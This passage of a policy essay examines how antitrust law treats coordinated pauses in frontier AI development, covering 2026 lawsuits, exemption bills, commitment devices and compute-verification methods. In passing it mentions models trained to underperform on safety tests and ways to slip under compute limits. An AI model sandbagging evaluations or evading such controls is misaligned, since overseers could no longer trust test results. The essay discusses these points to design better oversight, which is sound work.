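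A plaintiff would also argue that separate contracts with one auditor amount to a single agreement made through a go-between. This objection concerns the choice of intermediary.

A designer could remove most of the legal risk by dropping the cross-commitment, so that each developer pauses only when its own model fails. If every developer runs the same tests, this loses little protection, because similar models at other developers should fail too. But a developer whose model fails pauses while its rivals continue, which is the 0-against-4 outcome in the two-developer game, so it has a strong reason to hide the failure.

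### Why an effective pause proves an agreement

Felstead argues that a pause needs commitment, a duty to notify, verification and consequences for cheating to work, and that these features also prove that rivals agreed to it. Investigators look for them because cartels need them too.

A log of notices and inspections will defeat developers who deny that they made an agreement. If they announce the agreement, they have conceded that it exists, and the dispute is about what kind of agreement it is. The same records could then help them. A trigger tied to a failed danger test and a condition for resuming work are evidence that the members restricted no more than safety required, since a price-fixing cartel would have no use for either.

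Under the per se rule, however, no court would consider that evidence. Developers who want a verified pause therefore need legal protection before they build the verification, which would otherwise help prove a case against them.

### Pausing without an agreement

Some people argue that developers could avoid the problem by watching each other. One would announce a pause and another would follow, without either promising anything. US law tolerates this kind of behaviour in pricing. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it rejected a claim that regional telephone companies had conspired to stay out of each other's territories, because the complaint described little more than parallel behaviour. There is no obvious reason for courts to treat parallel pauses more harshly than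 parallel pricing.

The argument is sound within its limits, but real developers communicate. Courts can infer an agreement from parallel conduct combined with other evidence, such as messages between rivals or behaviour that makes no sense for a company acting alone. Felstead quotes a June 2026 essay by the Anthropic Institute, in which Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If rivals replied that they would too, a plaintiff would call the exchange an offer and an acceptance.

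Making a proposal in public does not fully protect a company. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, with inviting its only rival to collude, after its chief executive described on a call with stock analysts how the company would end a price war. AI developers have a better defence when they address the government, because the Supreme Court held in the *Noerr* case (1961) that companies may jointly lobby for a law even if it would reduce competition.

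Watching whether rivals pause also works only for conduct that developers can see. They would notice a delayed release at once, but might not discover a secret training run for many months. They could find out sooner by exchanging data about training, but the exchange would itself be evidence of an agreement.

A tacit pause can be lawful because nobody agreed to it, but that does not show whether it is good. Two sellers can lawfully keep prices high by watching each other, without any agreement, and buyers still pay more. A tacit pause also has no written terms for outsiders to read or challenge, and no end date.

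### The 2026 dispute over pacing AI

These questions stopped being hypothetical in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight sets out its three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, would get employee-like access to a company's systems and training. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
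2. **Coordination among companies in democratic countries.** Companies would agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate would have to pass safety checks before further development. They might also limit the computing power used in training, the kinds of training run, and the use of AI to improve AI.
3. **Global coordination.** Nondemocratic governments would join, with inspections to check compliance.

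The checkpoints require an agreement between rivals, unlike the embedded evaluators, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Global coordination would depend on governments. The Sherman Act does not bind governments when they make treaties, but companies would still want a domestic law requiring them to comply with the treaty.

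Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman, however, replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

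Antitrust officials, past and present, were unenthusiastic about an exemption. A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, collects their positions:

- **Andrew Ferguson**, chair of the FTC, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competition.
- **Lina Khan**, his predecessor, said existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products and contain no exception for AI.
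- **Stanley Woodward**, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that current law can accommodate coordination on safety, and offered a meeting to any leading laboratory with a concern.
- **Jonathan Kanter**, who ran the division before, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it, and that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products.

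Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* adds that Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity in seeking both.

These statements mostly concern conduct other than what Felstead warned about, so they contradict the warning less than they seem to. Sharing test results and reports of attacks is probably lawful now, and Felstead thinks so too. None of the four said that rivals may agree to develop more slowly, and the Mondaq analysis places release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation much closer to the limit of what is legal.

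On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence includes the public replies of 12 September and the July statement by laboratory employees about the pressure not to slow alone. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

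The plaintiffs' distinction between lawful and unlawful conduct roughly matches the law's, but they will probably struggle to prove their case. Public support for a proposal that asks for government permission is weak evidence of a secret or completed deal, although Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption helps them. They would also have to show that the deal harmed subscribers. Documents that the companies have to hand over could change this assessment.

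SpaceXAI has since tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published 16 November 2026). That ruling is procedural and does not settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

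Senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill, as Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. By 7 October, companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than a waiver for certain conversations, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

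On 12 November, four nonprofit organisations, including Public Citizen, sued for the opposite result, asking a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the claim rests on California's unfair competition law and alleges that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's property. If the nonprofits won, all five companies would have to stop without having agreed to do so. A settlement in which the companies accepted the same pause would raise the antitrust question again.

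The same companies face suits both for slowing down together and for not stopping. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed antitrust experts that month, and most opposed an exemption, while many wanted guidance from the agencies. One respondent warned that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against lost competition.

### Legal routes and their safeguards

Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to coordinate than the waiver debate suggests. That is probably right for joint testing and warnings, but few routes would protect a pause.

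| Route | Could it cover a pause? | Main safeguard | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business review letter | In principle | Officials examine a specific proposal | Does not stop private or state lawsuits |
| Statement like the 2014 one on cybersecurity | No | Covers only technical information | Does not bind courts |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Probably not | Excludes limits on sales and market division | Members can still lose under the rule of reason |
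| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Possibly | Government approves and supervises the agreement | Needs a willing President |
| July 2026 Senate draft | Yes | Members must prove their purpose | Members give notice but need no approval |
| Law requiring a pause | Yes | Binds everyone it covers, including newcomers | Companies may shape it to suit themselves |

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter saying whether the department would challenge it. Woodward's offer of a meeting suggests this route. A letter gives some reassurance, but the department can change its mind, and subscribers like those in the September lawsuit could still sue.

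In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished technical material, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, from information about prices, output, customers and strategic plans. The same distinction would suit reports of AI failures, but it doesn't address the pace of development. The agencies are also revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The version they withdrew in 2024 had a "safety zone" for research collaborations that faced at least three independent competing efforts. A pause among most of the leading AI companies could hardly meet that condition.

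**Registered research ventures.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to joint research carried out under a contract. Members who notify the government also risk only actual damages instead of triple damages. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks joint safety testing could qualify. The Act excludes agreements that restrict members' sales, divide markets or, in most cases, restrict members' other research, so it doesn't cover a pause in training. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses tied to specific dangers, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

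Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the President sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when conditions may threaten national defence. Members who follow an approved agreement have a defence against suits under federal and state antitrust law, unless they acted in order to break those laws. Federal officials chair the meetings and keep a transcript, and the Justice Department and the FTC monitor what members do. The Attorney General must also find that an arrangement that restricts competition less would not achieve the purpose, which is the fourth question in the harm test. Approval lapses after a set period unless officials renew it.

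Of the routes that already exist, this one has the best safeguards against a cartel. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic. Using it to slow production would be less natural, because the government would have to argue that frontier AI threatens national defence, perhaps through attacks on critical infrastructure, and a court might disagree.

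U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in July 2026. It would exempt companies from competition law when they share information about serious AI risks, or when they agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks. The listed risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in dangerous ways. Before starting a coordinated delay, companies would have to send the Justice Department a notice naming the risk and the scope of the restriction. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that all but an insubstantial part of their purpose was safety.

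That burden of proof is a serious safeguard, and it gives members another reason to spend what a pause saves them on safety research.

The rest of the draft is weaker. It explicitly withholds protection from price-fixing, market division and boycotts, but only in the part about sharing information. Price-fixing would still fall outside an exemption for delaying AI. Market division is harder to rule out, because each member could agree to limit deployment in another's field and call it caution. Extending the explicit exclusions to agreements on delay would be a simple improvement. The draft would also keep the notices from the public. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement whose members failed to prove their case, or one likely to increase the overall danger, but harm to buyers or newcomers is not a separate ground once the members have proved their purpose.

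Felstead considers a legal requirement to pause the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but also the least likely in the near term. The main House bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, does not appear to go that far. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says the bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and deals with transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep stronger laws.

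Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and it is still unclear what form any AI legislation will take (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced.

A legal requirement would remove the antitrust problem, but the rule could still be a bad one. Ferguson's worry about moats applies to legislation as much as to private agreements. However, newcomers and buyers can object to a public rule before it takes effect, while a private pause can begin before they know about it.

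## Building commitment devices that enforce only safety terms

A law can permit rivals to slow down together, but each would still gain by racing while the others held back. They need a commitment device to make their promises credible. However, most devices that could enforce a pause among AI developers could also enforce price fixing.

### How conditional commitments work

Shops often make conditional commitments. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) discusses newspaper advertisements in which a retailer names a price and promises to match any lower one. Suppose both sellers in the earlier pricing game advertise this way. A seller that cuts its price wins no customers, because its rival's price falls too, so it earns 1 instead of 3. Both therefore keep the monopoly price, even though the advertisements seem to favour buyers.

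Conditional promises can also contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by having each device respond to the other device (here, the text of the other shop's advertisement) rather than to the action it produces.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) had already applied this idea to software. Each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. Suppose both developers in the race game submit the same program, which restrains if the other program is identical and races otherwise. Both then restrain and earn 3. If A submits anything else, B's program races and A earns at most 1. Neither developer can gain by changing its program, so restraint is an equilibrium even if they play only once, regardless of their patience or the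 detection lag.

If each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, a stray space in one program would start a race. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a more robust program that usually simulates the other program and copies its move, but cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε. This stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. In the race game, a developer that always races earns 1 + 3ε against this program, so restraint is the better reply as long as ε is below 2/3. Two laboratories could cooperate this way using software they wrote separately, but so could two sellers who want to avoid leaving evidence that they exchanged code.

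Simpler commitment devices already exist. Chan and colleagues mention escrow, in which a third party holds money until each side has met its obligations, and assurance contracts, which take effect only when enough people have signed. A pacing agreement could use both. Each developer would put down a deposit that it would lose by racing, and the agreement would start only when every leading developer had joined.

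### Why the same device can hold up a cartel

Kalai and colleagues prove that for any two-player game with a finite number of moves, some set of conditional commitment devices can support every feasible outcome in which each player gets, on average, at least what it could guarantee itself. Economists call results of this type folk theorems. The devices are voluntary, since a player can choose to play without one, and the other player's device cannot react to what the first player then does. The result extends to any number of players if those punishing a deviator can coordinate.

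In the race game, each developer can guarantee itself 1 by racing. Commitments can therefore support mutual restraint, which pays 3 each, but they can also support much worse agreements. For example, B could always restrain while A races two times out of three. A would earn about 3.67 on average and B would earn 1, as much as it could guarantee itself by racing. Outsiders would lose about 3.33 on average, assuming, as before, that they lose 5 whenever anyone races.

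Members of a price-fixing cartel face the same payoffs as members of a safety pact, so commitment devices can do anything for the cartel that they can do for the pact. The devices also remove some of the usual obstacles to a cartel, because a rich enough set of them lets any number of sellers fix prices in a single round, even if the sellers are impatient.

The theorem describes what is possible in principle, assuming that everyone knows the payoffs and the devices always work. Players also have to settle on one outcome among many, which Kalai and colleagues think would be hard without some communication. But rivals negotiating a safety agreement are already communicating.

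One response is to limit the set of devices so that it supports fewer outcomes. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a designer might want only efficient or fair ones. Xiong (2018) goes further, claiming in the preliminary draft *Commitment Design* that a suitable protocol can always reach an efficient outcome. In both cases, however, "efficient" means efficient for the players in the game. The high price is efficient for two sellers because neither can do better without the other doing worse, so aiming for this kind of efficiency would not protect buyers.

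### Experiments with learning agents

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tested whether selfish software agents would learn to use contracts. One agent proposes payments that depend on what everyone does, and any other agent can veto the proposal. If they all accept, each can still act as it likes, but the payments happen automatically.

Their simplest contract makes a player who defects in a prisoner's dilemma pay the other player 1.5. The same contract works in the race game. If the other developer restrains, a developer earns 3 by restraining and 2.5 by racing. If the other developer races, it earns 1.5 by restraining and 1 by racing. Restraint is therefore better in both cases, as it would be with any fine above 1. Both developers would sign, because they each earn 3 with the contract and 1 without it. Two sellers could use the same fine to punish undercutting.

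Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the proposer can write sufficiently detailed contracts, and everyone can observe the whole game, every equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. (The type of equilibrium they use rules out empty threats.) Two features of this result should worry a designer:

- **It counts only the agents in the game.** Buyers and accident victims do not appear in the total.
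- **The proposer keeps the whole gain.** In the race game, A could demand a payment of 2 from B for signing. A would end up with 5 and B with 1, which is what B would have earned without a contract.

Letting several agents make proposals does not reliably fix the second problem, because the agents may then fail to reach the best total. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of payments, but this limit may also reduce the total.

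The experiments used five simulated games with two, four or eight agents. In one game, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns no reward. Agents trained separately tend to neglect the river. A contract that rewards agents for each piece of waste they remove gives some of them a reason to clean it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best joint outcome at all three group sizes. In the more complex games, a standard learning algorithm often struggled to find good contracts, but a purpose-built training method nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents. The exception was a two-agent harvesting game with so much room that the agents hardly got in each other's way. The purpose-built method also did worse than the single controller in a simple investment game.

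This evidence is encouraging but early. The games were small, nobody could evade a payment, and there were no outsiders to harm. The researchers wrote each type of contract by hand and let the agents choose only a single number, such as the payment for each piece of waste, so agents in the river game could not make a contract about anything else. The researchers wanted future systems to learn which facts to put in a contract. That would make contracts more useful, but it would remove the protection that this limit provides.

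*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* has since shown that programs which simulate each other can support many more outcomes than Oesterheld's could, but they need a shared source of random numbers to support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. That limit doesn't help buyers, because any program that cannot support a high price cannot support restraint either.

Language-model agents can now draft contract terms as code, so a designer who wants to allow only a narrow set of contracts has to impose that limit deliberately. How these agents behave under contracts needs to be tested.

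### What the device must leave out

Suppose the two developers each choose a development speed and a price, and play only once. The table adds up the payoffs from the earlier race and pricing games for each set of terms the device can enforce.

| The device enforces | Each member's payoff | Outsiders' payoff | Total for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2 | −5 | −1 |
| Price only | 4 | −10 | −2 |
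| Speed only | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Speed and price | 6 | −5 | 7 |

A device that enforces only speed is best for everyone taken together. But each member would earn 2 more if the device also enforced price, so members have a lasting reason to widen it, even if they set it up with good intentions. A purpose restriction stops them from doing so. It has to limit what the device can observe, what it can condition on and how it can punish.

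A device that receives no information about prices, customers, wages or sales cannot react to them directly. It can still receive the amount of computation used in training, the results of danger tests and evidence that safeguards are in place. However, some technical facts reveal market facts. The computing power a company uses to run finished models for customers probably tracks its sales closely, so a limit on it would act as an output quota. The device should therefore measure training computation separately and ignore computation that serves customers.

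A term can be harmful even if all its inputs are harmless. For example, a rule could cap each company's training in proportion to its past training without using any price data, but it would still divide the market.

The penalty should act on the source of danger, for example by stopping the training run that broke the rule. Shutting down all of the company's chips would also stop it from serving its customers, who would have to buy from the other members.

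### Four ways to restrict a device

| Method | What it blocks | How members could get around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed menu of terms | Anything not on the list | Choose numbers within a listed term that suit the leaders |
| Legal rule that voids other uses | Help from the courts | Use a program that collects penalties itself |
| Gatekeeper who approves each term | Disguised market terms, if the gatekeeper spots them | Mislead or influence the gatekeeper |
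| Hardware | Conditions that a chip cannot measure | Use discretionary licences or later updates |

A fixed menu of commitment devices is the easiest design to check because outsiders can read every item. It works by leaving out market terms. Keeping it short would not be enough, since a finite set of devices can come arbitrarily close to supporting every outcome in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, as they show. The main weakness is the numbers that members fill in. "Pause above X units of training" is a safety term, but members can pick an X that stops a particular rival.

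A legal rule that only makes market terms void is weaker than it seems. Article 101 already voids prohibited agreements, and cartels carry on because they seldom ask a court to enforce their deals. A program that holds members' deposits can also enforce terms without a court. The rule would do more if it imposed a penalty, for example by ending antitrust protection for the whole agreement as soon as members use the device to enforce a market term. That would expose them to triple damages for the pause as well.

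A gatekeeper can judge terms that nobody thought of when the menu was written, but it must check a term's purpose as well as its clarity. In the advertising example, Kalai and colleagues expect the newspaper or a legal body to reject promises that do not produce a definite price. This test of clarity would stop "we will undercut any rival by $50" but allow the price-matching advertisement. Members will also know their market better than the gatekeeper does, so they should have to show how a new term reduces danger.

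Hardware could restrict a device more firmly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that handles everything going in and out. To limit training, this processor attaches to each intermediate result a signed record of how much computation went into it. As the work moves between enclosures, their processors add to the record and block any step that would exceed the limit.

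The owner of such chips could bind them for a fixed period to a rule it could not cancel, and show rivals that it had done so. Rivals could take turns binding their chips in batches, so that none of them has to commit all its chips first.

These chips could not measure prices, or find out who benefits from a computation. Petrie and colleagues treat this as a limitation. A chip used to search for flaws in software gives no sign of whether its owner means to repair them or attack them. For someone trying to keep price-fixing out, the limitation is useful, since no rule running on the chip could respond directly to a price cut. But there are three ways for market terms to get back in:

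- **Licences.** Chips could refuse to run large training jobs, or any job, without a current licence from some authority. The authority can see prices even though the chip cannot, so it could refuse to renew the licence of a company that cut them.
- **Deployment rules.** The same chips could restrict where a model runs and on which machines. That would help keep dangerous models away from criminals, but rivals could also use it to divide up countries or customers.
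- **Updates.** Whoever controls the rules could change them later. Petrie and colleagues think that early versions probably couldn't restrict the content of future updates, and they see little guarantee that the people in charge would want to. A chip that enforces only safety terms today may not stay that way.

Petrie and colleagues describe a baseline set of rules that a chip falls back on when its licence runs out. If the baseline always allowed companies to run models that had already passed their safety tests, nobody could cut off a rival's sales by withholding a licence. But mistakes in the baseline would be hard to correct, and a permanently approved model might later turn out to be dangerous. Requiring several governments to sign each update would make it harder for one country to favour its own companies, but would do less to stop all the governments from agreeing to protect incumbents.

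The safest chip may be one that enforces nothing and only proves what its owner did. Petrie and colleagues note that this would give states no new power to coerce anyone. They also report a simple game model of an agreement between states, in which neither side gains by breaking away under these conditions:

- Early detection keeps a defector's chance of winning the race at 75% or less.
- The states believe that racing carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.
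- They don't value winning at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

If those beliefs are plausible, adding enforcement creates a risk of abuse and makes the agreement only slightly more stable. Enforcement matters more where detection is slow or a party does not fear punishment.

This hardware was still a proposal when the papers appeared. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it conceptual and recommends working in parallel on simpler mechanisms, such as licences and limits on which chips can be connected. Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers options ranging from new software through retrofits to redesigned chips. Rival states would need reasons to trust the factories as well as the designs, which *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats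 as a precondition for international use.

For now, a sensible design would combine a fixed menu of terms, a gatekeeper who approves changes to it, and the loss of antitrust protection for members who misuse the device. Once the hardware is ready, it could enforce the terms that depend on counting computation. Members could still secretly build a second device to fix prices, but the approved device should not make their cartel any easier to run.

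### One compute cap written three ways

A limit on training computation targets a likely source of danger, and a chip could enforce it. But training also improves products, so the limit slows that improvement and can decide who wins the market.

Suppose companies A, B and C used 60, 30 and 15 units of computation to train their current models. Next year they plan to use 120, 90 and 60, and a newcomer, D, plans to use 30. Any model trained with more than 80 units is dangerous unless its developer adds new safeguards, which only B has done. The table shows each company's training computation, with its market share in brackets. Market shares are calculated in proportion to training computation, which is crude because price and other features also affect what buyers choose.

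| Rule | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This year | 60 (57%) | 30 (29%) | 15 (14%) | 0 |
| Next year, no agreement | 120 (40%) | 90 (30%) | 60 (20%) | 30 (10%) |
| Equal cap of 80 | 80 (32%) | 80 (32%) | 60 (24%) | 30 (12%) |
| Cap of one-third above current size | 80 (57%) | 40 (29%) | 20 (14%) | 0 |
| Cap of 80 only for a company that fails a safety test | 80 (31%) | 90 (35%) | 60 (23%) | 30 (12%) |

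All three caps prevent A's dangerous model. The proportional cap also freezes the market as it was and shuts D out, because D starts from zero and a one-third increase leaves it there. This adds no safety, because the models it takes away from C and D were harmless. A would sign it even if there were no danger, because A would have 57% of the market instead of 40%, so the profit test should flag it. Designers should still expect someone to propose it, because members could defend it as fair on the grounds that everyone grows at the same rate.

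The equal cap lets smaller companies catch up and newcomers enter. Once they all reach 80 units, however, nobody can pull ahead by training a larger model, and they have to compete on methods, price and service. As training methods improve, 80 units will produce a more capable model, and models trained within the cap may become dangerous again. Members would then have to meet to choose a new cap, and each meeting would be a discussion among rivals about how fast to compete.

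The cap triggered by a failed test restricts competition least. It binds only A, and only until A adds safeguards that pass. B gains customers by being safer, which gives the others a reason to copy it. But this cap depends on a reliable test, and Petrie and colleagues describe the problem of developers training models to underperform on tests as very difficult and still open. Counting computation is simpler, so two states that distrust each other might reasonably prefer an equal cap. Counting can still miss a system made of several smaller models that each stay under the limit, so Petrie and colleagues suggest setting limits low enough to account for this.

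The triggered cap can also freeze the market if one company's failure stops everyone. If company A led and expected company B to overtake it, A could easily fail the test on purpose and keep its lead for as long as the pause lasted. A better rule would require the other companies to pass the same test before they trained beyond the level at which A failed. A's failure would still warn them, and A would gain nothing from failing.

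A quick way to spot a proportional cap, even a disguised one, is to swap the names of two members and see whether each one's limit changes. The equal cap and the triggered cap treat a company the same way whatever its name or history, but the proportional cap does not. This check only catches terms that favour particular members. A minimum price would pass it, so the menu still has to exclude market terms.

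### Using safety penalties to punish price cuts

Members can also use a genuine safety term to fix prices, even if the device never receives price data. They watch prices themselves and use the safety penalty against anyone who cuts prices.

The simplest way to use a safety agreement to prop up prices is to make false accusations. In the race game, a developer that cheats gains 1, so a fine F deters cheating if pF exceeds 1, where p is the chance of catching a real breach. A seller that undercuts its rival also gains 1. If members respond by accusing it of a safety breach, and the charge succeeds with probability q, the fine deters price cuts if qF exceeds 1. To stop cheating without propping up prices, the fine has to lie between 1/p and 1/q. If the mechanism catches a quarter of real breaches and upholds 2% of false charges, any fine between 4 and 50 will work. If members judge each other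 and uphold half of the false charges, no fine will work, because it would have to be above 4 and below 2.

Larger penalties are not always safer. They help when detection is poor, but they also make a weak accusation more threatening. It is better to improve detection first and have someone other than the members decide who broke the rules.

Who receives the fine also matters. In the contracts that Christoffersen and colleagues study, the other players receive the money, so a rival profits from a successful accusation. A fine of more than 1 paid into a public fund would deter racing just as well in the two-developer game, and accusers would gain nothing from it directly.

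Members might also overlook small breaches by companies that keep their prices high and punish the same breaches by companies that don't. A penalty that applies automatically leaves less room for this. If a person has to decide, written reasons for not punishing a breach would let an outsider compare the cases.

The hardest threat to remove is withdrawal. Members could agree that if anyone cuts its price, the others will leave the safety agreement and start racing again. Suppose the safety device holds firmly until somebody leaves. A seller that cuts its price gains 1 a period until the others notice. After that, it loses 2 a period from the price war and another 2 from the race. Sellers can therefore sustain the high price if

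d^L ≥ 1/5,

whereas without the safety agreement d^L had to be at least 1/3. With d = 0.9, they could keep prices high even if a price cut took 15 periods to discover, instead of 10. Most price cuts are visible much sooner, but secret discounts to large customers may not be.

A designer can weaken the threat by making members give notice before they leave. Requiring 12 periods' notice would cut the longest workable lag from 15 periods to 12. If members could leave only for a safety reason that an independent body had confirmed, the threat would largely disappear and the limit would return to 10. Members would then have to stay in an agreement that had turned out badly, at least until it expired.

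## Verifying compliance without revealing anything else

A limit on training protects nobody if members can break it unnoticed. Cartels have the same problem. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that every cartel member is tempted to cut its price in secret, so a cartel lasts only if members can detect the cuts. He thought public tenders were ideal for detecting them because the government opens sealed bids in public and names each bidder's price, so members cannot hide a lower bid. Private discounts are much harder to detect, and a seller may suspect them only when it loses customers it expected to keep.

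Verification is therefore what a safety pact lacks and what a cartel wants, because it shortens the detection lag L for both.

The verifier should learn only whether a member complied. The simplest way for rivals to check each other would be to open their data centres and records, but they would also reveal their model designs, customer data and growth rates to one another.

The verifier sometimes has secrets to protect too. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a company that sees a test in advance can train its model to pass it. He describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. The participants inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from several organisations without showing each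 other the data.

### The warhead test

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without giving them any other information. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version in *Nature* for nuclear disarmament, where an inspector has to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. The test compares the object with a template, a warhead that the inspector already has reason to believe is genuine. With invented numbers, it works like this:

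1. The inspector and the owner fire neutrons through the object, and detectors behind it count how many get through. Thick parts let fewer neutrons through, so the raw counts would form a picture of the design.
2. Before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count. A detector that should record 200 neutrons starts at 800, and one that should record 700 starts at 300.
3. If the object matches the template, every detector finishes at about 1,000. The picture is blank and reveals nothing about the design.
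4. To stop the owner from choosing starting counts that suit a fake, the owner has to prepare two identical sets of detectors. The inspector then decides at random which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the object.

If an owner prepares one set to match a fake, there is a 50% chance that it will be placed behind the template and produce the wrong picture. Over ten rounds, the chance of escaping detection is less than 0.1%.

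AI verification uses two features of this test. The owner commits to something before knowing what the inspector will check, and the inspector chooses at random. It also shares a limitation of the test, which can show that two objects match but not that the template was a real warhead. Similarly, a verifier can confirm that a company did the training it declared, but someone else has to decide whether that training was safe. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short science brief, notes that even developers find many properties of their models hard to verify, and describes computing power as more promising to check.

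### Methods for checking AI development

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, a verifier has to confirm that declared work happened as declared and followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody is hiding a data centre.

Most of the methods start with a hash, a short string that a program calculates from data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can practically work out the data from the hash. A company can therefore give the verifier a hash of each record as it works and keep the records themselves. If the verifier later asks for a record, the company has to produce data that matches the hash, so it cannot rewrite the record.

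| Method | What it measures | What the verifier learns | What the two sides rely on | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Which code and model a chip loaded | A signed statement of what ran | The chipmaker and its secret keys | On sale, but with limits |
| Re-running sampled work | Whether a repeat gives the same output | Pass or fail | A data centre that both inspect | Perhaps 1–5 years |
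| Network taps | Data entering and leaving a site | Hashes, then a verdict on samples | Guards and inspections at the site | Design only |
| Limiting unexplained output | How much output honest work cannot account for | A limit on smuggled data | Guards, and a device that all traffic passes through | Design only |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Whether recorded steps follow the declared procedure | That a stated claim is true | Mathematics and a network tap | Proof of concept in about 3 years, if the estimate holds |
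| Power meters | Electricity use | A rough limit on computation | The meter | Weak on their own |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Whatever staff disclose | Staff who are willing to talk | Ready, but uncertain |

The chip features in the first row (confidential computing) isolate and encrypt data while a chip works on it. Recent Nvidia chips already have them. Harack thinks they are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them if the United States or China tried hard to break them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, adds that current versions usually cannot handle the largest models and give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They may therefore work better between companies that answer to the same courts than between rival states.

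### Re-running sampled work

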